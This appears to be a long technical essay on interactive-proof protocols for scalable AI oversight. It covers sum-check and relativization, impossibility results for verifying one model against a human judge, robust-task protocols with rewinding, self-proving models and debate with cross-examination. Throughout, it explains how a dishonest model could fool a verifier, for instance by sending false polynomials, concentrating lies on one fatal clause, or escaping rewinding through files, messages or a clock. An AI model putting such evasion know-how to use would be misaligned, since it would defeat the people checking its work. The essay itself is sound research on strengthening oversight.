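A model that claims there are five compliant contracts has to send a false polynomial at the start, because the true one gives 4. Two different polynomials of degree *d* in one variable agree at no more than *d* points. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this to several variables, where two different polynomials of total degree *d* agree on at most a fraction *d*/*p* of the points, with *p* the size of the field. Here the false polynomial in *x* matches the true one for at most one of the 101 values that the verifier might pick. Any other value leaves the model with another false claim to prove in the next round. The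 three polynomials have degrees one, two and one, so the verifier accepts the false count with probability at most 4/101. A larger prime can make this bound as small as needed. If the verifier never picks a value where the false and true polynomials agree, the last round leaves a false claim about a single value of P, which the verifier can detect by calculating that value.

With 100 optional parts, the protocol takes 100 rounds instead of three. *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) introduced the technique to check the permanent of a matrix. Adi Shamir then extended it to all of PSPACE. PSPACE problems can involve claims such as "there is a move that wins against every reply", so Shamir's protocol uses products for "every" as well as sums. Products raise the degree of the polynomials, so he added dummy variables to keep it low.

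### The step that fails with a human judge

Now suppose there are no written rules, and a lawyer decides which contracts are acceptable. The model can predict the lawyer's verdicts and send polynomials as before, and every round works until the last. The verifier then needs the lawyer's verdict on contract (10, 3, 5), where the penalty clause has the value 10, the arbitration clause 3 and the city 5. No such contract exists to show the lawyer, because each part can only be in or out.

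The lawyer's eight verdicts determine the missing value. There is a unique polynomial with degree at most one in each variable that matches them, and its value at (10, 3, 5) is a weighted sum in which every verdict has a nonzero weight. For example, the contract with all three parts has the weight 10 × 3 × 5 = 150, and the contract with none of them has the weight (1 − 10)(1 − 3)(1 − 5) = −72. To calculate the value, the verifier would have to ask the lawyer about every possible contract, which is the work it was trying to avoid. It can't ask the model either, since a lying model would give whatever value supports its false claim.

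Fortnow, in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, proved that IP = PSPACE holds again for oracles that also encode their own low-degree extension. He was arguing against Sanjeev Arora, Russell Impagliazzo and Umesh Vazirani, who thought the theorem fails for some oracles because they break local checkability, the ability to check the record of a computation one small piece at a time. Fortnow replied that local checks still work with an oracle, as long as the checker can point to a question in the record instead of copying it out. If he is right, a person can still check any single step of a human-judged task, but the verifier loses the algebra that combines a huge number of checks into one.

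### Why no other protocol can work

A short argument shows that no protocol, however clever, can provide the guarantee. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1994) used this argument to prove a more general theorem.

Suppose a person answers 900 yes-or-no questions, and the result of the task is whether the number of yes answers is odd or even. This task is artificial but useful because changing any one answer changes the result. How many of the 900 answers does the verifier have to read to check a model's claim that the number is odd?

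Take any protocol that meets the 2/3 and 1/3 thresholds, and any set of answers with an odd number of yeses. An honest model convinces the verifier with probability at least 2/3. The verifier may choose its questions at random and in response to the model's messages, so it reads each answer with some probability. Let *p* be the lowest of these probabilities. If the person had answered that question the other way, the number of yeses would be even and the model's claim would be false.

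A cheating model can behave exactly as the honest model did with the original answers. Whenever the verifier doesn't read the changed answer, it sees the same things as before and makes the same decision, so it accepts the false claim with probability at least 2/3 − *p*. Soundness allows at most 1/3, so *p* must be at least 1/3. Since the changed answer was the one least likely to be read, the verifier reads each of the 900 answers with probability at least 1/3, and so reads at least 900 × 1/3 = 300 answers on average.

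In general, with *N* answers, completeness *c* and soundness error *s*, the verifier must read at least (*c* − *s*)*N* answers on average. A verifier that always accepts true claims, and accepts false ones at most 1% of the time, must read at least 891 of the 900 on average.

The model does not help. The verifier could ignore it, read all 900 answers one time in three, and otherwise decide by coin toss. It would be right with probability 2/3 and read 300 answers on average, which is already the minimum.

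Some realistic tasks have the same difficulty. Suppose a contract is sound only if a lawyer would approve every one of its 900 clauses. Start with a flawless contract, and put a mistake in the clause the verifier is least likely to check. The rest of the argument is unchanged, so the verifier again has to read at least 300 clauses on average.

### From a specially built oracle to a random one

The earliest result of this kind is in *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?* by Fortnow and Sipser (1988), who constructed an oracle for which some coNP problem has no interactive proof. The class coNP contains the problems in which every no answer has a short proof. One example is whether a judge would approve every *n*-bit document. A single rejected document proves a no, but to confirm a yes, the verifier would have to rule out a rejection anywhere among the 2ⁿ documents.

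They also conjectured that some coNP problems without an oracle have no interactive proofs. A year later, Lund and colleagues found interactive proofs for every coNP problem. They knew of no earlier theorem that had contradicted what a published oracle result seemed to imply. But their proof doesn't relativize, so the 1988 result still applies to human-judged problems.

Fortnow and Sipser built their oracle for the purpose, but Chang and colleagues showed that almost every oracle causes the same trouble, so the problem isn't limited to contrived judges. If coin tosses determine an oracle's answers, then IP differs from PSPACE for that oracle with probability 1. Their proof uses the problem of deciding whether the oracle answers yes to an odd or even number of the 2ⁿ strings of length *n*. Once *n* is large enough, any given verifier fails on at least a third of the possible sets of answers.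 For every verifier program, the chance of succeeding at *k* widely spaced lengths is therefore at most (2/3)^*k*, which shrinks to zero as *k* grows.

A real person doesn't answer by tossing coins, so the theorem doesn't prove that oversight fails with any particular person. But it does mean that oversight normally fails when the person is treated as a black box. If one model can prove its results to a verifier with little computation, something special about the person or the task must make that possible.

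Adding models doesn't help if they cooperate. Even provers who cannot communicate, as in MIP = NEXP, can all behave as they did before the answer changed. Chang and colleagues extend their results to this case, so MIP = NEXP also fails for almost every oracle. The argument doesn't apply to debate, because an honest opponent would point out the changed answer.

One version of the single-model guarantee holds for every oracle, but it is too weak to use. It only requires the verifier to accept true claims with probability above one half and false ones with probability below one half, however small the margin. Chang and colleagues proved that, under this requirement, one prover is enough for everything in PSPACE. For the 900 answers, the model would first state whether the count was odd or even after 450 of them. The verifier would toss a coin to choose one half, ask about the midpoint of that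 half, and repeat the process. After at most ten halvings, one answer would be left, and the verifier would check it with the person.

If a model reports a false total, at least one of its steps must be false, but the verifier's chance of reaching that step may be only about one in a thousand. To catch a false total reliably, the verifier would have to repeat the process so many times that reading all 900 answers would take less work.

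### Cheaters with limited computing power

These impossibility results allow the cheating prover unlimited computing power, which no AI model has. For ordinary computation, requiring only *computational soundness*, which means security against provers with limited computing power, helps a great deal. *Succinct arguments*, which blockchains already use, let a verifier check a computation of *t* steps in time that grows only like a power of log *t*.

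Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* that the advantage disappears when the computation itself queries a random oracle. (ROM stands for "random oracle model".) However *t* grows with the input length, some *t*-step computations have no protocol in which the number of verifier queries grows more slowly than *t*. This remains true if the prover and verifier can exchange many messages, and if soundness only has to hold against cheaters with limited computing power.

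Cryptographic assumptions don't prevent this kind of cheating because it takes little extra computation and doesn't require breaking a code. The cheating model runs the honest model's program. Whenever the program queries the answer that has changed, the cheating model gives it the opposite of the true reply, so the program behaves as if nothing had changed. This takes at most *t* more queries than an honest model would make.

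Barbara and colleagues also found a limit on how short the model's messages can be. Suppose the claim is that some document of length *t* would pass *t* checks by the oracle. The total length of the model's messages can't grow more slowly than *t*, even if the verifier can make many more than *t* queries. So in the worst case, a model can't replace a long document with a much shorter proof that a good one exists.

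### Proving the results of quantum computations

The odd-or-even problem is hard to check, but it also takes many questions to solve, so it doesn't settle whether one model could prove results that take few questions to find. If an ordinary computer can find the result, a proof is pointless because the verifier could ask those few questions itself. A proof could still be useful for results found by a quantum computer, which can ask about many strings in a single question. BQP is the class of problems that quantum computers can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. It lies inside PSPACE, so without an oracle a single prover can convince an ordinary verifier of any BQP result.

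*BQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* (Bouland, Huang and colleagues, 2026) constructs an oracle for which this fails. The construction uses a problem called Forrelation, in which the oracle provides two very long lists of yes-or-no answers. The task is to decide whether one list is correlated with the Fourier transform of the other. The Fourier transform describes how strongly a list contains each of many repeating patterns. A quantum computer can do noticeably better than chance with one query. But a polynomial-time verifier, even with the best possible prover, accepts correlated lists and purely random ones with probabilities that differ by only an exponentially small amount.

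Bouland and colleagues describe the verifier's best chance of accepting as a tree of calculations, which takes an average wherever the verifier tosses coins and a maximum wherever the prover chooses a reply. They prove that no such tree of polynomial depth can tell the two kinds of list apart. Changing one answer can't prove this, because no single answer has much effect on a correlation. A follow-up, *EQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* (2026), extends the result to problems that a quantum computer can solve without error in at most three queries.

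Several provers who can't communicate would be enough for these problems. *A Relativizing MIP for BQP* (Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol with two such provers that works for every oracle. The provers claim to know an exponentially long table that describes the state of the quantum computer after each step. The verifier asks one prover for all the entries it needs for a spot check and the other for one of those entries, chosen at random. The second prover doesn't know which check the verifier is doing, so the two risk contradicting each other unless they both stick to one fixed table.

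Together, the two results give the first oracle for which IP and MIP differ. In his 1989 doctoral thesis, Fortnow asked whether such an oracle exists, as he recalls in *Open No More* (2026).

Nobody can ask a person a quantum question, so this has little direct bearing on checking contracts. But it shows that two cooperating models can sometimes do what one can't. Adding models still doesn't give a guarantee for all human-judged results, because Aaronson and colleagues point out that Fortnow and Sipser's oracle rules it out for any number of cooperating provers too.

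### Does a theorem have to relativize to matter for AI safety?

In 2025 Irving's team at UK AISI proposed, as a rule of thumb, that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. Their main reason is that people resemble oracles, so the last step of the sum-check protocol fails for human judgment. Guan and colleagues add that we don't know what abilities future AI systems will have, and a theorem that holds for every oracle doesn't require us to know them.

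Irving's team attached several caveats. They hadn't defined exactly what counts as a non-relativizing result. They also said that a useful exception could be good news, since techniques that don't relativize are often more powerful. The rule is meant for cases where something like a person does the verifying, and other methods may be available when the verifier is stronger. A theorem can also relativize and still be useless. An oracle for human judgement represents the limits of human intuition, but not those of the AI's intuition.

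Taken literally, the rule seems too strict. A theorem that covers only judges whose answers follow some pattern could be very useful if human judgement follows the same pattern.

One could also try to replace the black-box human judge with a neural network trained to imitate them. Anyone with the network's weights can write out its calculations, so the verifier could use the sum-check protocol or a succinct argument to check what the network would conclude. But the guarantee would cover only the network's verdicts. Someone would still have to show that these match the human's, including on whatever strange work the untrusted model produces.

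The single-model guarantee is false if it must hold for every possible judge, which is worse than being blocked by a barrier. A theorem of this kind therefore requires a different guarantee. Chen and colleagues keep the single model and assume either that the result would still hold if a few answers changed or that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. Debate instead adds a second model that competes with the first.

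## Single-model proofs for restricted kinds of task

The impossibility argument relies on changing the result by changing one human answer. Many tasks are less sensitive to a single answer. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues published single-model protocols for tasks whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the answers are wrong. The protocols work for every judge on such tasks.

### Robust tasks

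Suppose a task consists of 900 yes-or-no questions for a person, and the result is whether more than half of the answers are yes. A model sends a list of all 900 answers, with 600 yeses, and reports a majority. If the report is false, at most 450 of the person's real answers are yes, so at least 150 entries in the list are wrong. Each time the verifier checks a random entry with the person, the chance of finding an error is at least one in six. The chance that 26 checks all miss the errors is at most (5/6)²⁶, which is less than 1%. If the result were instead whether the number of yeses is odd, the same reliability would take at least 891 questions.

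A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. If 600 of the 900 true answers are yes, the majority is still yes after any 149 changes, so ε is 149/900, or about 0.17. To make a false result look right, a model has to misreport more than a fraction ε of the answers, and *k* random checks miss every misreported answer with probability at most (1 − ε)^*k*. The verifier therefore needs only a small multiple of 1/ε checks, however many answers there are.

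The definition needs more care when later questions depend on earlier answers, because changing one answer may change the questions that follow. Chen and colleagues count only the changed answers themselves, not later answers that are correct for the questions the altered run asks.

The verifier also has to know ε. In a majority vote, the margin in the model's list shows how many lies a false result would require. If the margin is small, the verifier can make more checks. More complicated tasks have no visible margin like this. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

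Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a plain majority vote hardly needs a model. The verifier could ask the person roughly 45 randomly chosen questions out of the 900 and be about as reliable. The model is useful when the task involves further computation on the answers or uses earlier answers to choose later questions.

### Checking a list that is too long to read

With 900 answers, the verifier can read the whole list and count the yeses. This becomes impractical if there are a billion answers or the task does a lot of computing with them. For such cases, Chen and colleagues use an *interactive proof of proximity*, a protocol that checks a property of a long list while reading only a few entries. Because it reads so little, it reliably rejects only lists that are far from having the property, meaning that more than a fraction ε of the entries would have to change for the list to have it.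 Robustness guarantees that if the claimed result is false, the true list of answers is this far from every list that would lead to that result.

The simplest version is for non-adaptive tasks, in which no question depends on an earlier answer:

1. The model carries out the task and keeps a list of every question with its answer.
2. The model and the verifier run the proof of proximity for the claim that this list leads to the reported result. By the end, the verifier has chosen the entries it needs to see, roughly 1/ε of them.
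3. The model sends those entries. The verifier puts each question to the person and compares the answers.
4. The model proves that these are the questions the task calls for. Otherwise it could swap a hard question for an easy one and report the easy answer truthfully. In a non-adaptive task the questions follow from the input by ordinary computation, so a standard interactive proof is enough.

If a cheating model sends the true entries in step 3, the proof of proximity is in effect run on the true list, and the verifier will almost certainly reject. The person's reply exposes a false answer, and step 4 very probably exposes a false question. The person sees only real questions. The polynomials that caused trouble in the sum-check protocol remain, but they describe only the ordinary part of the computation.

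The verifier saves less computing time than human time. Its computing time grows with εℓD, where ℓ is the number of questions and D is the length of the longest chain of steps in the task. With a million questions and an ε of 0.1, this is at least 100,000 steps. A task that tolerates 10% wrong answers also tolerates 0.1%, so the verifier can use an ε of 0.001 instead. This cuts its computing time a hundredfold, but the person has to answer a hundred times as many questions.

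### When questions depend on earlier answers

Suppose a company receives 900 letters. A person first judges whether each one is a complaint. The procedure then puts the complaints into batches of ten, in order of arrival, and asks the person whether each batch describes a dangerous fault. It reports whether most batches do. Step 4 does not work without changes in this adaptive task, because which letters belong in batch 40 depends on all the earlier judgements of which letters are complaints.

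A second proof of proximity, for the claim that the first-round answers lead to this particular batch 40, would not fix this, because the contents of a batch aren't robust even if the final result is. If the model falsely calls one early letter a complaint, every later complaint shifts by one place and every later batch changes. The second proof would show only that *some* list close to the true one produces the batch the model sent. Many lists are close to the true one, so the model could use one for batch 40 and another for batch 41, depending on which batches the verifier asks about. Its answers would then not belong to any single run of the task with few errors, so robustness would guarantee nothing.

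Chen and colleagues solve this with checksums. At the start, the model sends a short summary of its list for each round, computed so that no two lists close to the true one have the same summary. For example, if the model can change at most one answer, the sum of the positions of all the yeses is a good enough checksum. Changing answer 17 from no to yes raises the sum by 17, and no other single change does that. Longer checksums, built from error-correcting codes, work when the model can change many answers. In every later proof, the model must also show that its list matches the checksum, which ties it to one list per round.

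The number of questions for the person now grows with *d*/ε, where *d* is the number of rounds, which is a serious drawback for long tasks. If every question depends on the previous answer, there are as many rounds as questions, and the verifier would do better to ask the person every question.

In another version, Chen and colleagues avoid the factor *d* by using a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the whole list. The model sends the fingerprint and proves that it knows a matching list that leads to the claimed result. The verifier then picks 2/ε random entries to check with the person. If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the probability that every check misses the wrong answers is at most *e*⁻², about 14%. But this version is secure only against cheaters with limited computing power.

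### Restoring the model to an earlier state

In October 2026, Guan and colleagues replaced the hash with rewinding, which is possible because the prover is an AI model. Whoever runs the model can save its state, ask it a question and then restore the saved state, leaving the model with no memory of the question. Guan and colleagues call a protocol that uses rewinding a *rewindable interactive proof*.

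Rewinding lets a verifier question a single model much as detectives question two suspects in separate rooms, so that neither answer can be adjusted to fit the other. Without rewinding, a lying model that never sends its full list could make up each entry to fit its earlier answers. With rewinding, the verifier returns the model to the point where it should have settled on a list, asks for one entry, then returns it to the same point and asks for another. Each reply can depend only on the entry requested, so together the replies amount to a fixed list.

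The model's list contains the oracle's answers and a record of every step of the computation. The model encodes the list so that any two valid lists differ in many places, which lets the verifier detect an invalid list by reading a few entries. The verifier picks (ln 6)/ε of the oracle questions at random, or 18 when ε is 0.1, and asks the person to answer them. If the result is false, this sample misses every wrong answer with probability at most 1/6. The other ways to cheat add at most 1/6, so the verifier accepts a false result with probability at most 1/3. Repeating the protocol can make this probability as small as desired.

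Guan and colleagues prove that this works for every oracle and every task that is ε-robust on the given input, even against a cheater with unlimited computing power. An honest model always convinces the verifier, and its running time grows linearly with the size of the task. The number of rounds in the task no longer affects how many questions the person must answer.

The table compares the protocols for robust tasks at a fixed chance of error, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. The input length is *n*.

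| Protocol | Questions for the person | Verifier's computing time | Secure against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, non-adaptive tasks | 1/ε | εℓD + 1/ε + *n* | Any cheater |
| Chen and colleagues, adaptive tasks | *d*/ε | *d*(εℓD + 1/ε + *n*) | Any cheater |
| Chen and colleagues, with a hash | 1/ε | 1/ε + *n* | Cheaters with limited computing power |
| Guan and colleagues, with rewinding | 1/ε | 1/ε + *n*, after reading the task's description once | Any cheater the verifier can fully rewind |

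The main assumption, given in the last entry, is that the verifier rewinds all of the model's storage. Guan and colleagues stress that soundness fails otherwise. If an AI agent can write files or send messages, the verifier must restore those too. A clock could also break soundness, because the model could make its answers depend on the time. The method therefore suits a developer who runs the model in a sealed virtual machine. A customer who reaches the model over the internet would have to trust the provider to do the rewinding.

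Rewinding doesn't remove the need for robustness. Guan and colleagues prove that one rewindable model can convince a verifier of exactly the same claims as several models that cannot communicate, and the impossibility argument also applies to those models. Rewinding does improve efficiency. If the verifier makes 100 queries, replacing the rewindable model with two separate ones can raise the chance of error from 1/3 to more than 99%, so the verifier would have to repeat the protocol many times.

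### An experiment with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues also built the protocol and measured the resources it required. The judge was a small image classifier of the kind Irving and colleagues used in their first debate experiment. It saw only six bright pixels of a handwritten digit and identified the digit correctly from 59% of random views. The task was to query this judge about many random views of one image and report whether most of its answers were a given digit.

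The number of views ranged from 256 to 2²⁶, or about 67 million. At every size, the verifier's median number of queries to the judge was between 74 and 80, and its chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion. The number of queries barely changed because the median robustness, ε, stayed close to 0.31, and about 77 checks are enough at that level, whatever the size of the task.

The computing times were less favourable. For the largest tasks, the verifier took about an eighth as long as computing the result directly, while the model's side took about 60 times as long. At 256 views, the verifier took about 7,000 times as long as direct computation. These comparisons understate the benefit because the judge's verdicts were already stored in a table. If each verdict had taken real time to produce, the difference between 80 queries and 67 million would have far outweighed all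 the other computing time.

The experiment is good evidence that the protocol is practical to run, but it provides little evidence about which tasks are robust. Guan and colleagues chose 50 images for which at least an eighth of the verdicts in the 256-view task could change without affecting the result. The task was also a plain majority vote, which the verifier could have estimated by sampling.

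### A contract with one fatal clause

The earlier contract is sound only if a lawyer would approve all 900 clauses. Suppose the lawyer would reject just one. A model that misreports the lawyer's verdict on that clause reverses the result, so the task isn't robust for any ε of 1/900 or more. The 26 random checks that were enough for the majority vote would include that clause only about 3% of the time.

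Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by putting each question to several people and taking the majority answer. This doesn't help with the contract, because redundancy protects against mistakes scattered at random, and a cheating model can concentrate its lies on the fatal clause. If eleven lawyers judge every clause, there are 9,900 answers, but the model has to misreport only six of them to get a majority on that clause. That is one answer in 1,650, a smaller fraction than before.

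Combining the lawyer's 900 verdicts differently can't help either. If some method gave the right result for every contract despite 10% wrong answers, the rewindable protocol would need only 18 questions to reach an error of 1/3. But any protocol with that error has to ask at least 300 questions on average.

Chen and colleagues defend the robustness assumption by pointing out that people make mistakes anyway, so a result that changes with a few of their answers isn't very meaningful. This is convincing for ratings and surveys, but much less so for the contract, where the fatal clause is a real defect and missing it could be very expensive. A security hole in a long program is similar. For such tasks, spot checks support only the weaker claim that few parts are bad. If at least 5% of the clauses were bad, 90 random checks would miss them all less than 1% of the time. The verifier could run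 these checks without a model, but they wouldn't show whether the contract is void.

### Judges whose answers form a polynomial

Chen and colleagues have another protocol that doesn't need robustness and could handle even a single fatal answer. Instead, it makes the strong assumption that the judge's answers come from a low-degree polynomial, which the verifier can query at any point, including points that don't correspond to real questions.

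Algebrization is a barrier elsewhere, but it helps here because IP = PSPACE algebrizes, so single-model proofs still work if the verifier can query a low-degree extension of the judge. A model can no longer cheat by changing only one answer, because two different low-degree polynomials differ almost everywhere.

The new protocol needs just one query, however many questions the task requires. For example, suppose the judge computes *z*² + 1 modulo 101, and a task requires its answers for 3 and then 5. The true answers are 10 and 26.

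1. The model finds a polynomial that passes through the questions, G(*i*) = 2*i* + 1, so that G(1) = 3 and G(2) = 5. It puts G into the judge's polynomial and gets F(*i*) = 4*i*² + 4*i* + 2, which gives the answers 10 and 26.
2. The model commits to G and F by a cryptographic method that prevents it from changing them later. It also proves that the task gives the claimed result when run with these questions and answers.
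3. The verifier picks a random number, say 10. The model reveals that G(10) is 21 and F(10) is 38.
4. The verifier asks the judge about 21. The answer is 442, which is 38 modulo 101, so the verifier accepts.

A model that lied about either answer would have to commit to a false F, which could match the true F at no more than two of the 101 points. Real versions use a much larger field. With a million questions, a judge of degree 100 and a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, a false F would pass with probability below 10⁻³⁰. The protocol is secure only against cheaters with limited computing power, because the commitments in step 2 rest on a cryptographic assumption.

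A human judge couldn't answer the query in step 4, for the same reason that the lawyer couldn't judge contract (10, 3, 5). One could try to describe the judge with a formula instead. If a lawyer scored contracts by adding up weights for 100 features, the verifier could work out the formula from 101 scores and wouldn't need the lawyer again. If the score also depended on combinations of up to three features, the formula could have 176,851 coefficients, and checking with a single query would save a lot of work. But nobody has shown that human judgement fits a formula like this. Chen and colleagues describe their protocol as a first step towards judges that a simple machine learning model could learn.

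A database is a more plausible candidate. Any table of N yes-or-no entries has a low-degree extension with about log₂ N variables, so a million entries need only 20 variables. Whoever holds the table can calculate the extension's value at any point as a weighted sum of the entries, in one pass through the data. A trusted archive could offer this for a fixed dataset, and the verifier would use it once per task. This would be worthwhile for a long computation that consults the data many times, but not for a simple count, which the archive could do itself. The live web is a harder case because it keeps changing and no single trusted party holds all of it.

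### Tasks that need no human judgement

If a task has an exact mathematical specification, the verifier doesn't need an oracle, and the protocol behind IP = PSPACE works unchanged. The remaining difficulty is getting a neural network to act as the honest prover. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training *self-proving models*, which give an answer and then prove it to a fixed verification program.

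Soundness is the stronger half of this guarantee because it holds for every input. Completeness holds only on average, meaning that the model will probably give a correct answer and convince the verifier when the input is drawn at random from a specified distribution. Amit and colleagues emphasise that ordinary accuracy figures don't guarantee that any particular answer is correct. If a model is right 99% of the time, its user can't tell which answers are in the other 1%. A self-proving model may fail just as often, but its wrong answers almost never pass the verifier.

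To test the idea, Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. Such an answer has a short proof. For example, the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21, because both are multiples of 21 and 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071 = 21. Any number that divides both 462 and 1071 also divides the left side of that equation, so it divides 21 and can't be larger. A model that wrongly answered 7 couldn't complete the proof, because adding or subtracting multiples of 462 and 1071 always gives a multiple of 21.

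A lecture at MIT presents two ways to train such a model. In transcript learning, the model imitates records of successful proofs. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, it tries to prove its own answers, and training rewards the attempts the verifier accepts. Amit and colleagues prove that their training method succeeds under certain assumptions. If these assumptions fail in practice, the model will convince the verifier less often, but soundness is unaffected because it depends only on the verifier.

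This makes the guarantee very strong where it applies, but somebody has to write the verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that self-proving models rely on hand-designed verifiers and proof systems, and explores training the verifier as well. A trained verifier might cover more tasks, but someone would have to show that it is sound.

The protocols for robust tasks also need a specification, though a looser one. Human judgement can settle individual steps, but someone must first write down which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a single model could prove its results on a task for which nobody can write such a procedure.

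## Two competing models checking any human-judged result

Adding a second model that gains by exposing the first one's errors removes the need for robust tasks. The hoped-for theorem is that a polynomial-time verifier can reach the right answer by watching two models argue, provided both play as well as possible. It covers every oracle and every problem that a program with polynomial memory can solve by querying that oracle. Irving and colleagues proved this in 2018 for a judge that is an ordinary polynomial-time program, and the proof carries over to any oracle. The result is written DEBATE = PSPACE, where DEBATE is the class of problems that such debates settle.

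### A debate as a two-player game

Suppose two companies take turns adding clauses to a contract until it has 100, choosing between two standard wordings for each clause. Can the first company ensure that a lawyer will approve the result, whatever the second company does? There are far too many possible contracts to show the lawyer all of them.

Irving and colleagues call the debaters Alice and Bob. Here Alice argues that the answer is yes and chooses the first company's clauses, while Bob argues that it is no and chooses the second company's. The verifier shows the lawyer only the finished contract, and Alice wins if the lawyer approves it.

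In symbols, Alice's claim is ∃*x*₁ ∀*x*₂ ∃*x*₃ … ∀*x*₁₀₀ O(*x*₁, …, *x*₁₀₀) = 1, where ∃ means "for some choice of", ∀ means "for every choice of", and O is the lawyer's verdict. The debater who is right can always win. If the claim is true, Alice has a first clause that lets her win whatever Bob replies, and the same holds at each of her later turns. If it is false, Bob has a winning reply to whatever Alice does.

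The number of turns determines which problems a debate can settle. A verifier with no debaters can settle problems in P. If Alice makes one statement, she can give a short proof, so the verifier can settle problems in NP. Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀, and a polynomial number of turns is enough for all of PSPACE, because every PSPACE problem translates into a claim of this form. Debates can't go beyond PSPACE, since a program can work out who wins by trying every possible debate and erasing each one before starting the next. Li and colleagues trace the idea to work by Chandra and others in 1981.

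### Settling 900 answers with one question

Most tasks don't look like games, but halving can turn them into games. Take the 900 yes-or-no answers again, where the result is whether the number of yeses is odd or even. Suppose the number is even but Alice claims it is odd. Both debaters can predict the person's answers.

1. Alice has to state whether the count was odd or even after the first 450 answers. She says odd, which is true. But this commits her to an even count for the last 450, which is false.
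2. Bob picks the last 450. Alice now has to state the parity for answers 451 to 675, which also commits her to a parity for answers 676 to 900. One of the two must be false, and Bob picks that one.
3. After at most ten halvings, a single answer is left. Alice is committed to the claim that answer 733, say, is yes.
4. The verifier asks the person question 733. The answer is no, and Alice loses.

If Alice's original claim is true, she can tell the truth throughout, and the person will confirm the last answer whichever halves Bob picks. If it is false, choosing halves by coin toss would rarely lead to the false answer, but Bob reaches it every time. In the 900-clause contract with one fatal clause, Bob can also name that clause, so the lawyer has to read only that one.

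Halving works for any program with polynomial memory. Such a program may run for exponentially many steps, but Alice can state what its memory contains halfway through, and Bob can pick the half that contains an error. After a polynomial number of rounds, their disagreement is down to a single step. If that step is a question to a person, the memory contains its exact wording, and the verifier asks the person that question.

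The proof holds for any oracle because a debate, unlike the sum-check protocol, only asks the lawyer real questions. Debate therefore works even with random oracles, for which a single prover almost always cannot prove everything in PSPACE.

The verifier in a debate can also be very simple. Gezer (2026), in *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error*, shows that a verifier with a fixed number of coin tosses and a memory that doesn't grow with the input can settle every problem in P with as small a chance of error as desired.

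### Cross-examination

Halving requires Alice to write out the contents of the program's memory, so it fails when they are too long for the verifier to read. Barnes and colleagues met a similar difficulty in their physics debates, where dishonest debaters kept changing what they claimed to have meant. One argued that water spills out of a tub when trapped air escapes from an iceberg floating in it, because the iceberg's displacement increases. "The iceberg's displacement" could mean the volume of ice and air below the waterline or the volume of ice alone. Only the second volume increases, and that doesn't make the tub overflow.

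Barnes and colleagues' remedy is cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent restored to the moment when the opponent made the claim. As with rewinding, the copy can't adjust its answer to what happened later. If several copies answer differently, the questioner can show the judge the contradiction. They found that this seemed to help in practice.

In theory, cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP. Suppose Alice claims that the enormous tiling puzzle with a dozen kinds of tile has a valid plan. Bob can ask one copy of Alice which tile goes on a certain square and another copy which tile goes next to it. Neither copy knows the other's question, so their answers amount to a fixed plan. If no valid plan exists, two neighbouring tiles in that plan must clash, and Bob shows the judge those two.

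Answering at random wouldn't keep Alice from being caught. With twelve kinds of tile, the most common answer for each square comes up at least one time in twelve. The plan made of these most common answers must also contain a clash, and Bob can repeat his two questions until both clashing tiles come up. Repeated questions don't hurt an honest Alice with a valid plan, because her copies always give the same answers.

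This argument also works for any oracle. Whether two tiles go together could be a matter of human taste, and the verifier would only have to ask a person about one pair. But Bob has to know where the clash is, which means he has to know what Alice's copies would say. That is plausible if both debaters are copies of one model.

Barnes and colleagues suspect, however, that the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side could improve on alone. A debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent but predictable to its own copies, even though all of them may be the same model. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where both members of a team must make the same move. Training on such a game might never converge.

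### Pointers into an unlimited table

Cross-examination still requires Bob to write down which square he is asking about. Paul Christiano suggested replacing written positions with pointers, labels that refer to places in a table of any size. Alice commits to a table that records a whole computation, with a row for each step and a column for each memory cell. Each entry follows from at most three entries in the row above. The debaters can pass pointers to each other and to the verifier. They can also move a pointer one place at a time, and the verifier can check each move. Bob points to an entry that doesn't follow from those above it, and the verifier checks only those few entries.

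Debate with pointers can solve any problem in RE, the class of problems for which some program eventually confirms every yes answer, given unlimited time and memory. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) uses pointers in a form of amplification to solve every problem that a computer can solve at all. No real computer has unlimited storage, so these results are of theoretical interest only.

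All three classes also have protocols in which the provers don't compete. Those protocols encode the computation as polynomials, so they fail for some oracles.

| Class | Protocol for ordinary computation | Protocol for every oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One untrusted prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two cooperating provers who cannot communicate | Two competing provers who can cross-examine each other |
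| RE | Two cooperating provers who cannot communicate but share entangled quantum particles | Two competing provers with pointers into an unlimited table |

The protocols for ordinary computation are sound even if all the provers are dishonest and planned their lies together, but the protocols for every oracle are not, because they rely on the provers competing with each other.

### Whether real debaters would play well enough

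DEBATE = PSPACE assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally. A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* objects that nobody can build such debaters. If physical machines can't solve problems outside P, and PSPACE contains such problems, then no real debater plays optimally on all of PSPACE. A theorem about optimal play would therefore not show that real debaters are safe. Another commenter replies that knowing what would happen under optimal play is still useful.

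The computing power an honest debater needs depends on the task. To debate the 900 answers, a model only has to predict and count them. On harder tasks, an honest debater may be unable to find the flaw in a long argument, and later protocols try to limit the computing power it needs.

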